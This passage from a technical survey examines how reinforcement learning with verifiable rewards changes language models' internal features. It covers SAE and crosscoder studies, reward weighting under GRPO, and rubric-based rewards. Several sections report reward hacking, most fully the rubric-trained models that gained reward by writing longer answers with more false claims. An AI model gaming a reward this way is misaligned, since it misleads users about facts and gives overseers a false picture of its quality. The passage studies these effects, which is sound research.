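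Each side's evidence has a weakness. A model's repeated failure on a problem doesn't prove that it can't solve it. Wu and colleagues' starting model failed most graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt but solved them all given enough attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. If a model gets one of eight sampled answers right, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already favours. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6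 per cent.

The total number of problems a model can solve can therefore fall even as it learns to solve some new ones. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.2 per cent success rate fails 256 times in a row 60 per cent of the time. They got more informative evidence by training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Every sampled answer to such a problem is wrong, so this training can only push the model away from its usual mistakes. That was enough for the model to solve more problems, but it doesn't show that the solutions required anything new inside the model.

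*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Training can lock in a wrong approach to such a problem before the model has sampled a right one. These losses do not always occur. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent during RLVR on OLMo 2 1B, a gain of three problems out of 128.

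*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. Small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long derivation. A model that gets each of 40 steps right 70 per cent of the time solves the problem about six times in ten million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail in all of 256 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Training can therefore make a problem solvable in practice just by making familiar steps more reliable. Counting solved problems can't distinguish this from learning a new kind of step, which is a reason to look at features.

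### The features that moved

Du and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics, from step 0 to step 600, using one SAE for all of them. They call the method Fixed-SAE Track. About ten of the 12,288 features accounted for most of the drift at layer 27, and they changed gradually. These are the labels for six of the features that changed most:

| Change during training | What the feature fires on |
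|---|---|
| Strengthened | arithmetic operators |
| Strengthened | the edges of LaTeX formulas |
| Strengthened | paragraph and step breaks |
| Strengthened | the start of a new reasoning step |
| Weakened | the people, objects and units in the problem |
| Weakened | connecting text between steps |

The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, the deepest layer examined. As with DPO, larger drift in late layers doesn't show that training mainly altered those layers. The sizes are also uncertain, because a comparison between training runs lists drifts of 0.1 to 0.8 for features in the same dictionary, which must be on a different scale.

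The direction of change is more dependable. The main features moved the same way under GRPO and REINFORCE, and across four algorithms the full lists of feature drifts had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Du and colleagues also looked for features whose activation rose with the reward, and again found mostly features for line breaks, step boundaries and markdown. This is a weak check, because any two quantities that rise steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate.

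An SAE may also be better at finding formatting than reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a simplified case in which an activation contains a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and a reasoning component that takes a different form each time. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 along one direction, while the reasoning component has the same total length but is spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. A sparsity rule that removes everything below 0.2 keeps the cue and deletes the whole reasoning component. Line breaks and the boundaries of LaTeX expressions are also recurring cues, so a list of changed features may overstate how much RLVR trains formatting.

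### Better reasoning or more readable answers?

The experiment rewarded a correct number only if it appeared inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. Du and colleagues therefore used three measures. Strict accuracy is the share of responses with the right answer in the required format, and lenient accuracy is the share with the right answer in any format. The tag rate is the share that use the required format, whether or not the answer is right. In one of their examples, the starting model correctly arrives at 7 but omits the tags, and the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds them. This change raises strict accuracy but not lenient accuracy.

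To test whether the strengthened features cause the improvement, they added those features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Reinforcement learning raised the tag rate almost sixfold but lenient accuracy by only an eighth, so most of the improvement in strict accuracy came from using the tags more often. Steering reproduced the full improvement in strict accuracy, although the paper's abstract says it recovers around 80 per cent, which doesn't match these figures. Steering along random directions had no comparable effect.

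The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the steered model got 23 right under strict scoring and the trained model 21. The steered figures also come from the best of four steering strengths; at twice that strength, strict accuracy fell to zero. The model has only 28 layers, so a vector added at layer 27 acts almost directly on the next-token scores. The experiment is good evidence that a few directions are enough to make the starting model format its answers, but it provides little evidence about the computation that produces those answers.

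Other comparisons also suggest that some of the gain comes from how the model presents its answers. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points of strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems, but only 3 points of lenient accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every benchmark when the grader accepted a correct answer in any box in the response. A few worked examples in the prompt, which show the model what an answer looks like, can also produce much of the gain from training. In a further test by Du and colleagues, examples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, nearly matching the trained model's 76.0 without examples. They explained less of the gain on the harder MATH-500 problems, where they raised accuracy only from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while the trained model reached 61.4.

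Longer training also seems to improve more than the format. About 86 per cent of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. Du and colleagues traced the plateau to a learning rate that shrank on schedule. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, against 0.300 for the base model, and the tag rate rose from 0.108 to 0.983. They interpret the lenient gain as a modest improvement in reasoning. If this test also had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems, which could just about be due to chance. Format can also affect the lenient score, because the grader takes the last number in a response that has no wrapper, and that number may not be the intended answer.

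Du and colleagues then asked whether the newly solved problems had been out of the base model's reach. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But a single sample was correct 23.5 per cent of the time, so the problems were never far out of reach. The result shows that RLVR made the model more reliable on school mathematics, but not what happens on problems that the base model almost never solves.

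### Reasoning features that steering cannot supply

Some features appear to matter for the arithmetic itself. Du and colleagues selected a small set of reasoning features that were highly active in the base model's rare correct answers, responded more to hard problems than to trivial ones, grew stronger during training and dominated late in each response. Ablating these features in the trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. The model still wrote in orderly steps but got the numbers wrong. Ablating a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and ablating the reasoning features hardly affected scores on tests of general knowledge or logic.

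The trained model therefore needs these features, but adding them to the base model did little to improve its reasoning. The best method, holding them at a chosen level, gained 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. During a response, the features stay active in the trained model and fade in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the features belong to a computation the model has to sustain, which a constant vector can't replace. A constant vector also ignores timing, and a feature that helps while the model multiplies two numbers may do harm while it reads the question. The experiment can't show whether RLVR creates reasoning features, because Du and colleagues selected only features that were already active in the base model.

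Bangera and Gupta tested whether RLVR changes how OLMo 2 1B represents mistakes. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the error from the activations at a later step. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 RLVR checkpoints, with no trend. A probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the answer token but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. RLVR seems to have changed how this model states its answer more than how it represents errors in its reasoning.

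But the earliest of those checkpoints came after 200 steps of RLVR. If this model changed as quickly as the one Du and colleagues studied, most of the change happened before the first measurement. First-attempt accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points between the first checkpoint and the last, so there was little improvement that a change in representation could explain.

### Backtracking and "wait" in distilled models

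Reasoning models often write "wait" and then check or abandon a step. Most studies of the features behind this behaviour use the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained with SFT to imitate answers from R1, its large reasoning model. These studies are therefore evidence about imitation, not RLVR. This difference may matter because Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model however many attempts both were given, while their RLVR models did not always beat theirs.

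In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the distilled Llama 8B model and its base. They estimated how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features raises or lowers the probability of "wait" as the next word, then examined the 50 strongest in each direction. The features that promote "wait" mostly fire during backtracking. Those that suppress it are more varied, and steering with them made the model start over, express uncertainty or finish its answer. More of the suppressing features than the promoting ones appeared specific to the distilled model. But the crosscoder used the standard sparsity penalty, which is known to mislabel shared features as specific to one model, and the examples of steered text all come from a single problem.

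More hesitation doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Troitskii and colleagues steered with four of these features on 100 mathematics problems. Responses became 21 to 45 per cent longer, but accuracy stayed near 81 per cent for three features and fell to 61 per cent for the fourth. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) models the difference between a distilled Qwen 7B model and its base as a set of sparse features added to the MLP blocks. Only 2.4 per cent of these features produce the hesitation words, and removing them shortened responses, often without lowering accuracy.

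In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of the base Llama 3.1 8B that makes the distilled model backtrack when added to its activations. Adding it to the base model does not have this effect. They infer that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

Researchers have also searched for reasoning features without starting from a particular behaviour. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues trained an SAE on the distilled Llama model and looked for features tied to the vocabulary of human reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested that SAE along with others. They took the 100 features that best separated mathematical reasoning from web text and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary web text.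 This alone activated 77 of the 100 features to some degree. Across all the models they tested, the share ranged from 45 to 90 per cent.

A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 features that didn't respond to inserted words: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 features passed this test. The test is demanding, and running it on a few well-understood features would show how many of those pass. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single one would pass. Still, their result means that a feature that activates on "wait" or "let me check" is poor evidence of a reasoning process.

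R1 itself went through large-scale reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the first public SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter model. Early experiments suggested that R1 differs qualitatively from ordinary language models and needs different steering techniques. But an SAE for the finished model alone can't show which features are new, because that requires a comparison with R1's base model.

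### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, directly compared reinforcement learning with distillation. They used a very small SAE to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model toward that kind of step. They then ran the two models side by side, and the base model continued unsteered unless the two predicted different next tokens. In that case, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the base model generated its token with that category's vector added.

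The result is a hybrid in which the base model writes and the reasoning model decides when to steer. Recovery is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes. For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 per cent on a mathematics test, its RL-trained version 95.8 and the hybrid 81.8, so recovery was 20.7/34.7, or 60 per cent. On average, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for four RL-trained models. For four distilled models the paper gives 11 per cent, though its full results average to about 8. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

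| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL only | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill | distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. Their controls support the claim that the vectors matter. In two RL-trained pairs, choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model.

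The contrast between the two kinds of training is less certain. An RL-trained model writes text closer to its base model's, so there is less to reproduce. The hybrid steered 5 to 12 per cent of tokens for the RL-trained models and 12 to 24 per cent for the distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of vectors may be too crude to reproduce the larger difference in the distilled models. The method also helps the base model considerably, because it trains the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens and uses that model throughout. Even so, the hybrid left 40 to 50 per cent of the gap open on the harder problems for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Any new features would have to be in that remainder, though simpler explanations, such as badly chosen steering strengths, could also account for it.

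### When is a feature new?

It might seem natural to call a feature new if the base model's dictionary doesn't contain it. But a large dictionary can rebuild any direction at all:

v = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

The activations that Du and colleagues studied have 1,536 dimensions, and their SAE has 12,288 feature directions. If those features can be combined with any coefficients, some combination equals any vector that training could produce, so no direction would count as new. An SAE rules out most combinations by allowing only a few active features, 32 in this case, and no negative coefficients. Whether a direction counts as new then depends on how many old features the researcher allows in the combination and how much error they accept.

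Whether a feature counts as new can depend on how many existing features a researcher combines when looking for a match. Suppose training produces the direction v = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)/2, where d₁ to d₄ are feature directions from before training that have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The cosine between v and each of them is 0.5, so a researcher who looks for the closest single feature would find a poor match and call v new, even though the four together match it exactly. The combination is itself new if the four features never fired together before training.

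Defining a new feature by how the model uses it gives different answers again. The direction that Ward and colleagues found was present in the base model but caused backtracking only in the distilled one, so distillation gave an existing representation a new effect. For RLVR, this suggests measuring separately whether a direction exists before training, whether the model ever activates it, and whether later layers respond to it, though most studies measure only one of these.

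An SAE trained on all checkpoints together could in principle reveal a new feature as one that never fires at the start of training but fires regularly later. But the SAE of Du and colleagues left 52 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54 per cent at the end, so it could easily have missed a new feature. It also learned only from the ends of prompts, so it might have no direction for a feature that first arises in the middle of a solution. Smaller SAEs are more stable across random seeds. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature SAE with five seeds, 93 per cent of its features reappeared, compared with about 30 per cent in earlier work on large SAEs. But an SAE that sorts sentences into only 15 categories is too coarse to pick out one new feature among thousands.

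A synthetic task could settle part of this question, because the researcher who builds the task knows which features a model needs to solve it. If a model lacked one of those features and learned the task through reinforcement learning, that feature should appear in the SAE. Du and colleagues announce a benchmark of this kind but report no results from it.

### Small models and short runs

The experiments on features also used settings where new features were least likely to appear. Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly for 600 steps, on problems that it could often solve already. Such a model can earn more reward without new features, by formatting its answers better and producing correct ones more often. Du's team saw similar formatting features strengthen in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the ablations at those sizes were inconclusive. Bangera and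 Gupta used an even smaller model and only school arithmetic.

These results therefore don't contradict *ProRL*, whose claim is about long training on tasks that the base model fails. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training, better exploration or interaction with an environment over many turns would change their conclusion. To test this inside a model, researchers would need checkpoints from a long run, tasks that the base model fails in thousands of attempts, and a dictionary that covers the activations in the middle of the model's solutions.

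## How does the make-up of the reward decide which features change?

The formatting features that Du and colleagues saw strengthen may reflect their reward, which required answers to appear inside tags or a box. A different reward might have strengthened different features. Researchers have often changed the parts of a reward, or their weights, and measured how the model's behaviour changes, but few have looked at how its features change. The GRPO formula helps here because it shows which parts of a reward a model can learn from, and these are often not the parts with the largest weights.

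### Small parts of a reward can dominate

GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a hard problem four times and is wrong every time, but two of the answers earn 0.1 for following the required format. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the well-formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If two answers had instead been correct and earned a reward of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the format on this problem as strongly as it would have reinforced the right answer.

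The format matters much less when correctness also varies. Rewards of 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0 give advantages of about 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Good formatting adds only about 0.2 to an answer's advantage here, compared with 2 in the group of wrong answers. Once every response is well formatted, the format reward has no effect. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues omitted the division by the standard deviation, which keeps the effect of each part of the reward in proportion to its size. The advantages would then be ±0.05 in the group of wrong answers and ±0.5 in the group with two correct ones.

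The same reasoning applies to any property c of a response, such as its length. If A is the advantage and r the reward, then within a group

mean(A·c) = corr(r, c) · sd(c)

The left side measures, to a first approximation, how strongly the update favours responses with more of the property. It is zero for a property that all the responses share. The update also reinforces properties that accompany high rewards without causing them, as the exponential tilt does. Features that distinguish the better-rewarded responses should therefore tend to strengthen.

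Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often each part of a reward varies. They trained two models that accept images, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo 2 7B, on physics problems, with a group of eight responses per problem. Their rubric gave a weight of 0.50 to correctness, 0.15 to the right physical principle, 0.15 to sound reasoning, 0.10 to the right unit and 0.08 to format. Correct answers were rare, so correctness alone would have provided a learning signal in only 28 per cent of Molmo's groups and 39 per cent of Gemma's. The full rubric raised these shares to 89 and 95 per cent.

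The extra signal did not produce more correct answers. These are the accuracies in per cent on new problems, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | Gemma 4 | Molmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Format | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Format and correctness | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| Full rubric | 17.8 | 4.9 |

During rubric training, Molmo's score for naming the right principle rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and its score for units from 0.70 to 0.86, while correctness stayed near 0.06 out of 1. Within a group, the principle and unit scores correlated only weakly with correctness (0.24 to 0.42), so the model could raise them without solving more problems. Molmo's rubric results varied widely between runs, but neither model did better with the rubric than with the simpler reward.

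A reward with more parts can also help. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite search queries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains only successes or only failures with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1 and a group contains G = 8 attempts, all eight fail in 43 per cent of groups. In the reported runs, a right-or-wrong reward varied within only 6.5 per cent of groups, while a graded reward that combined search results with a rubric varied within 44 per cent. The graded reward improved one measure of search quality by up to 6 per cent. Under the right-or-wrong reward, only about 18 per cent of groups contained all failures, so most of the rest apparently contained all successes. In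 those groups, the graded reward could still teach the model to prefer the better of several successful queries.

### Weighting correctness against format

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, varied the reward for tool use, in which a model writes a structured request for a program to carry out. Their standard reward gives 1 point for the required format and between −3 and 3 points for correctness. The correctness score depends on how well the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values match a reference call:

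correctness = 6 · (points earned / points possible) − 3

A call that earns three quarters of the possible points scores 1.5.

In one experiment, Qian and colleagues reduced the correctness range to run from −1 to 1, so that a perfect call earned no more than good formatting. After normalisation, this matters only in groups where both format and correctness vary. If every response is well formatted, dividing all the correctness scores by 3 leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of four responses that covers each combination of right or wrong and well or badly formatted, the smaller range nearly triples what good formatting adds to the advantage, from 0.33 to 0.89, and lowers what a right call adds from 1.97 to 1.79.

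The table gives percentage scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use. "Declines" is how often the model correctly avoids calling a tool when no available tool fits the request.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B: overall | Declines | Qwen 3B: overall | Declines | Llama 3B: overall | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.4 | 82.5 | 33.0 | 56.0 | 22.1 | 66.1 |
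| Standard | 46.2 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 44.1 | 62.2 |
| Equal weights | 39.5 | 16.4 | 51.8 | 78.1 | 42.5 | 59.6 |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.7 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 88.8 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Standard plus a reward for longer reasoning | 33.2 | 4.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 | 45.0 | 63.8 |
| Correctness all or nothing | 36.7 | 12.2 | 51.4 | 77.8 | 36.0 | 61.9 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should count for more than format and that partial credit helps. With equal weights, the smallest Qwen model wrote calls about as accurately as with the standard reward on one large group of tests (78.6 against 78.0 per cent), but it nearly stopped declining to call a tool (see the "Declines" column). The equal weights had more effect on when this model calls a tool than on how well it writes the call. With the all-or-nothing reward, Llama's ability to decline hardly changed, but its accuracy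 on the same group of tests fell from 74.4 to 52.0 per cent.

The effect of a reward therefore depends on the model. The paper gives one score per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also measures only behaviour, not internal features. If separate features control whether to call a tool and how to write the call, these trained models would be a good place to look for them.

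### Gains from a meaningless reward

RLVR can substantially raise scores even when the reward is spurious, meaning that it doesn't measure correctness, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A random reward is an extreme case. On average, it doesn't correlate with any property of the responses, so the formula above predicts no consistent change, and a consistent gain must have another source.

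One possible explanation for gains from random rewards is clipping, the limit that GRPO sets on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Random rewards could therefore favour tokens that were already likely. This would help a model whose usual way of answering is good and do little for others, so a gain in one model family would be poor evidence about another.

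A random reward is a useful control in studies of features. If a formatting feature strengthens as much under a random reward as under a reward for correct, well-formatted answers, then rewarding correctness or format does not explain the change.

### Rubrics mostly reward what a response contains

For open-ended questions in medicine or science, developers can give each prompt its own rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria and labels each by importance. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, a response that meets only the first and third earns 1.3/2 = 0.65.

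The best version instead gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, it improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7 per cent on hard science questions. An overall mark makes the reward harder to analyse, because no one knows how much weight the judge gave each criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics of this kind and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6 per cent depends on whether statements are true or on leaving something out. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics, the share of "presence" criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

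The responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. On medical prompts, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's response 85.8 per cent of the time, but judges without it preferred the starting model's response 78.4 per cent of the time. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This happened even though the judge model used in training applied the rubric fairly accurately.

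A weaker judge model, GPT-4o-mini, was more likely to give undeserved credit. Early in training on medical prompts, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit, and this rose to 65 per cent by the end. With the more accurate judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

These results fit the formula for advantages. If longer responses meet more criteria, length correlates with reward within each group, and training favours longer responses. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, so they showed only a correlation between the balance and the longer answers. They also did not measure any features. It would be natural to check those that human preference data often strengthen, such as the features for lists and headings.

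### A tool-use feature

Shportko and colleagues looked for the features behind tool use by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that Qian and colleagues had trained with the ToolRL reward. They trained 48 crosscoders on 40,000 samples of web text and 40,000 examples of tool use. Of these crosscoders, 36 reserved sections of the dictionary for each model and 12 did not. The crosscoders also differed in dictionary size, number of active features and sparsity penalty.

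The main measure is "tool correctness". A response passes if the tool name in its call roughly matches any tool listed in the prompt, even if that tool doesn't suit the request or the parameters are wrong.

To find candidates for steering, the researchers looked for features that fire often on tool-use text and rarely on web text. In one crosscoder at layer 13, seven features reserved for the trained model qualified. They then amplified a feature's contribution to the trained model's activations:

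h′ = h + (α − 1) · f · d

Here f is the feature's current value, d is its direction and α is the steering strength. With α = 32, amplifying a single feature raised tool correctness by 65 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 82), or 26 of the 40 test prompts. Amplifying one feature raised correctness by at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best result of 70 points, though one of its features alone gave 47.5. The researchers did not retest the best settings on new prompts.

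The feature mostly detects the template of a tool call, firing on the markers around calls and responses and on standard text for parameters. The selection method favours such features because the template appears throughout the tool-use text and almost never on web pages. Steering multiplies the feature's activation, so it has an effect only where the feature already fires. The ToolRL prompt describes the template and includes its markers, so steering may work largely by amplifying those instructions.

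One example in the paper suggests that the feature affects whether the model makes a function call more than whether the call is useful. The prompt listed seven functions for handling lists and text. Without steering, the model asked the user for more details, but with steering it made up a request to split a list into chunks and wrote a valid call for it. This is scored as an improvement, although asking for details was probably the better response.

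Merely replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction also improved tool correctness, from 19 to 50 per cent on average. This is surprising because reconstruction loses information. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder filters out noise. Another possibility is that reconstructions resemble typical tool-use text, which made up half of the training samples.

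The same procedure raised the base model's tool correctness from 0 to 6.8 per cent, but the model never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders. The researchers infer that both models share some directions for choosing a tool, while the exact template depends on features specific to the trained model.

This would make sense if the format part of the reward had created or strengthened the template features, but the study can't show that it did because it has no model trained without the format reward. Qian and colleagues also report starting from Qwen's instruction-tuned models, so a comparison with the base model probably includes changes from earlier post-training. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that the base model lacked the ability to use tools, and they did not test it with a better prompt. Running the same analysis on the ToolRL variants with equal weights or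 all-or-nothing correctness would test the reward's role more directly.

### Rewards from different domains

Olmo 3 has four RL-Zero models, one each for mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general mixture. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested these four models and two later versions trained for longer on mathematics and code. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the responses differed in meaning.

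On average, the RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity across 15 tasks. The two Olmo 3 models that went through SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning kept 38 and 34 per cent. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got 49 to 61 per cent of their first attempts right, close to the base model's 56 per cent, and all the models solved 94 to 97 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts. In story writing, which none of the rewards targeted, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, and a judge preferred their stories about half the time.

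These results concern behaviour, and the averages don't show how the mathematics model differs from the code model. But the models suit a study of features, because they share a starting point and were trained without SFT or DPO. A joint crosscoder could identify features that strengthen in every domain and features that strengthen in only one. The prompts also differ between domains, however, so the reward might not be the only cause of these differences.

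### Training on a model's own features

SAE features can also become part of the training signal. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted feature values from the reward to discourage unwanted traits, and SARM computes its whole reward from features. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses features to decide which tokens in a response deserve credit. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so a wrong answer also lowers the probability of the correct steps in that response.

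SAEPO encodes each token's activation with an SAE that stays frozen throughout training. It then compares the token's features with those in other responses to the same problem. If s⁺ is the average similarity to correct responses and s⁻ the average similarity to incorrect ones, the token's score is

S = ρ · (s⁺ − s⁻)

The factor ρ is twice the number of correct or incorrect responses, whichever is smaller, divided by the number of responses in the whole group. With two correct responses out of eight, ρ is 0.5, so similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 give a score of 0.1. SAEPO standardises these scores and adds a multiple of them to the ordinary advantage, so a useful step in a wrong answer can have a positive advantage.

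On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, SAEPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 35.6 to 38.7 per cent. Almost half of that gain came from one test, AMC. Using raw activations instead of SAE features gave 36.5 per cent, and reversing the sign of the scores gave 25.5 per cent. The scores clearly affect learning, but sparse features beat raw activations by only about two percentage points in this experiment.

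In geometry and algebra problems, the highest-scoring features fire on subject terms such as "volume" and "radius", and the lowest-scoring ones fire on punctuation and connecting words. SAEPO might therefore reward mathematical vocabulary as much as sound reasoning. To check this, Zhao and colleagues had a language model make small edits to the base model's solutions. Introducing an error lowered the score of the edited tokens by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, and fixing an error raised it by 0.16. The scores therefore partly reflect whether individual steps are correct.

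A feature may stop being a good measure once training rewards it. The model's activations can change until the frozen SAE no longer detects the same property, or the model can learn to write text that activates the feature but lacks the property researchers had in mind. Ma and colleagues activated most of the "reasoning" features they tested by inserting a few words into ordinary text, so a model rewarded for those features might simply use the words more often.

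SAEPO offers some protection because it compares correct and incorrect responses from the current model, so mathematical vocabulary that appears in both largely cancels out. But the edits used the base model's solutions, so they don't show whether the scores still track errors late in training. Repeating the edits on the final model or relabelling the features from its own text would test this.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, largely avoid the problem by using features only to choose training problems. They group SAE features into 256 clusters and select problems that cover the kinds of mathematics the starting model gets wrong. They also favour problems on which the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem s times in G attempts, the weight for this is

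(s + 1)(G − s + 1) / ((G + 2)(G + 3))

When the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves four times gets a weight of 0.23, and one it never solves gets 0.08. The method beat the best alternative by about 4 percentage points on two Qwen models and by 0.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Because the selection happens before training, the model can't earn a higher reward by changing its features.

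A reward based on a model's internals may raise accuracy for a reason other than the intended one. Lilienthal and colleagues added a reward for attending to the non-white parts of an image, to make the model look at relevant content. Molmo's accuracy on the physics problems rose from 8.5 to 9.7 per cent, and its attention became more concentrated. Rewarding attention to randomly chosen regions gave about the same accuracy, while adding noise to the attention values before scoring them lowered it to 5.0 per cent or less. The gain apparently depended on scoring the model's real attention, but not on favouring relevant content.

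### An experiment that varies only the reward

None of the experiments in this section varies only the reward and compares the resulting features. Lilienthal and colleagues come closest, since they measured how concentrated attention was after training with different rewards.

A direct test would start every run from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, algorithm and learning rate. The rewards could be correctness alone, format alone, both at two different weights, a rubric, and random numbers, each with several training seeds. Repeating some runs without dividing by the standard deviation would test whether normalisation is why small parts of the reward have a large influence.

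Researchers could then train one crosscoder on all the models, using both identical text and each model's own responses, and check model-specific features with latent scaling. Comparing checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model would help distinguish the kind of change from its size.

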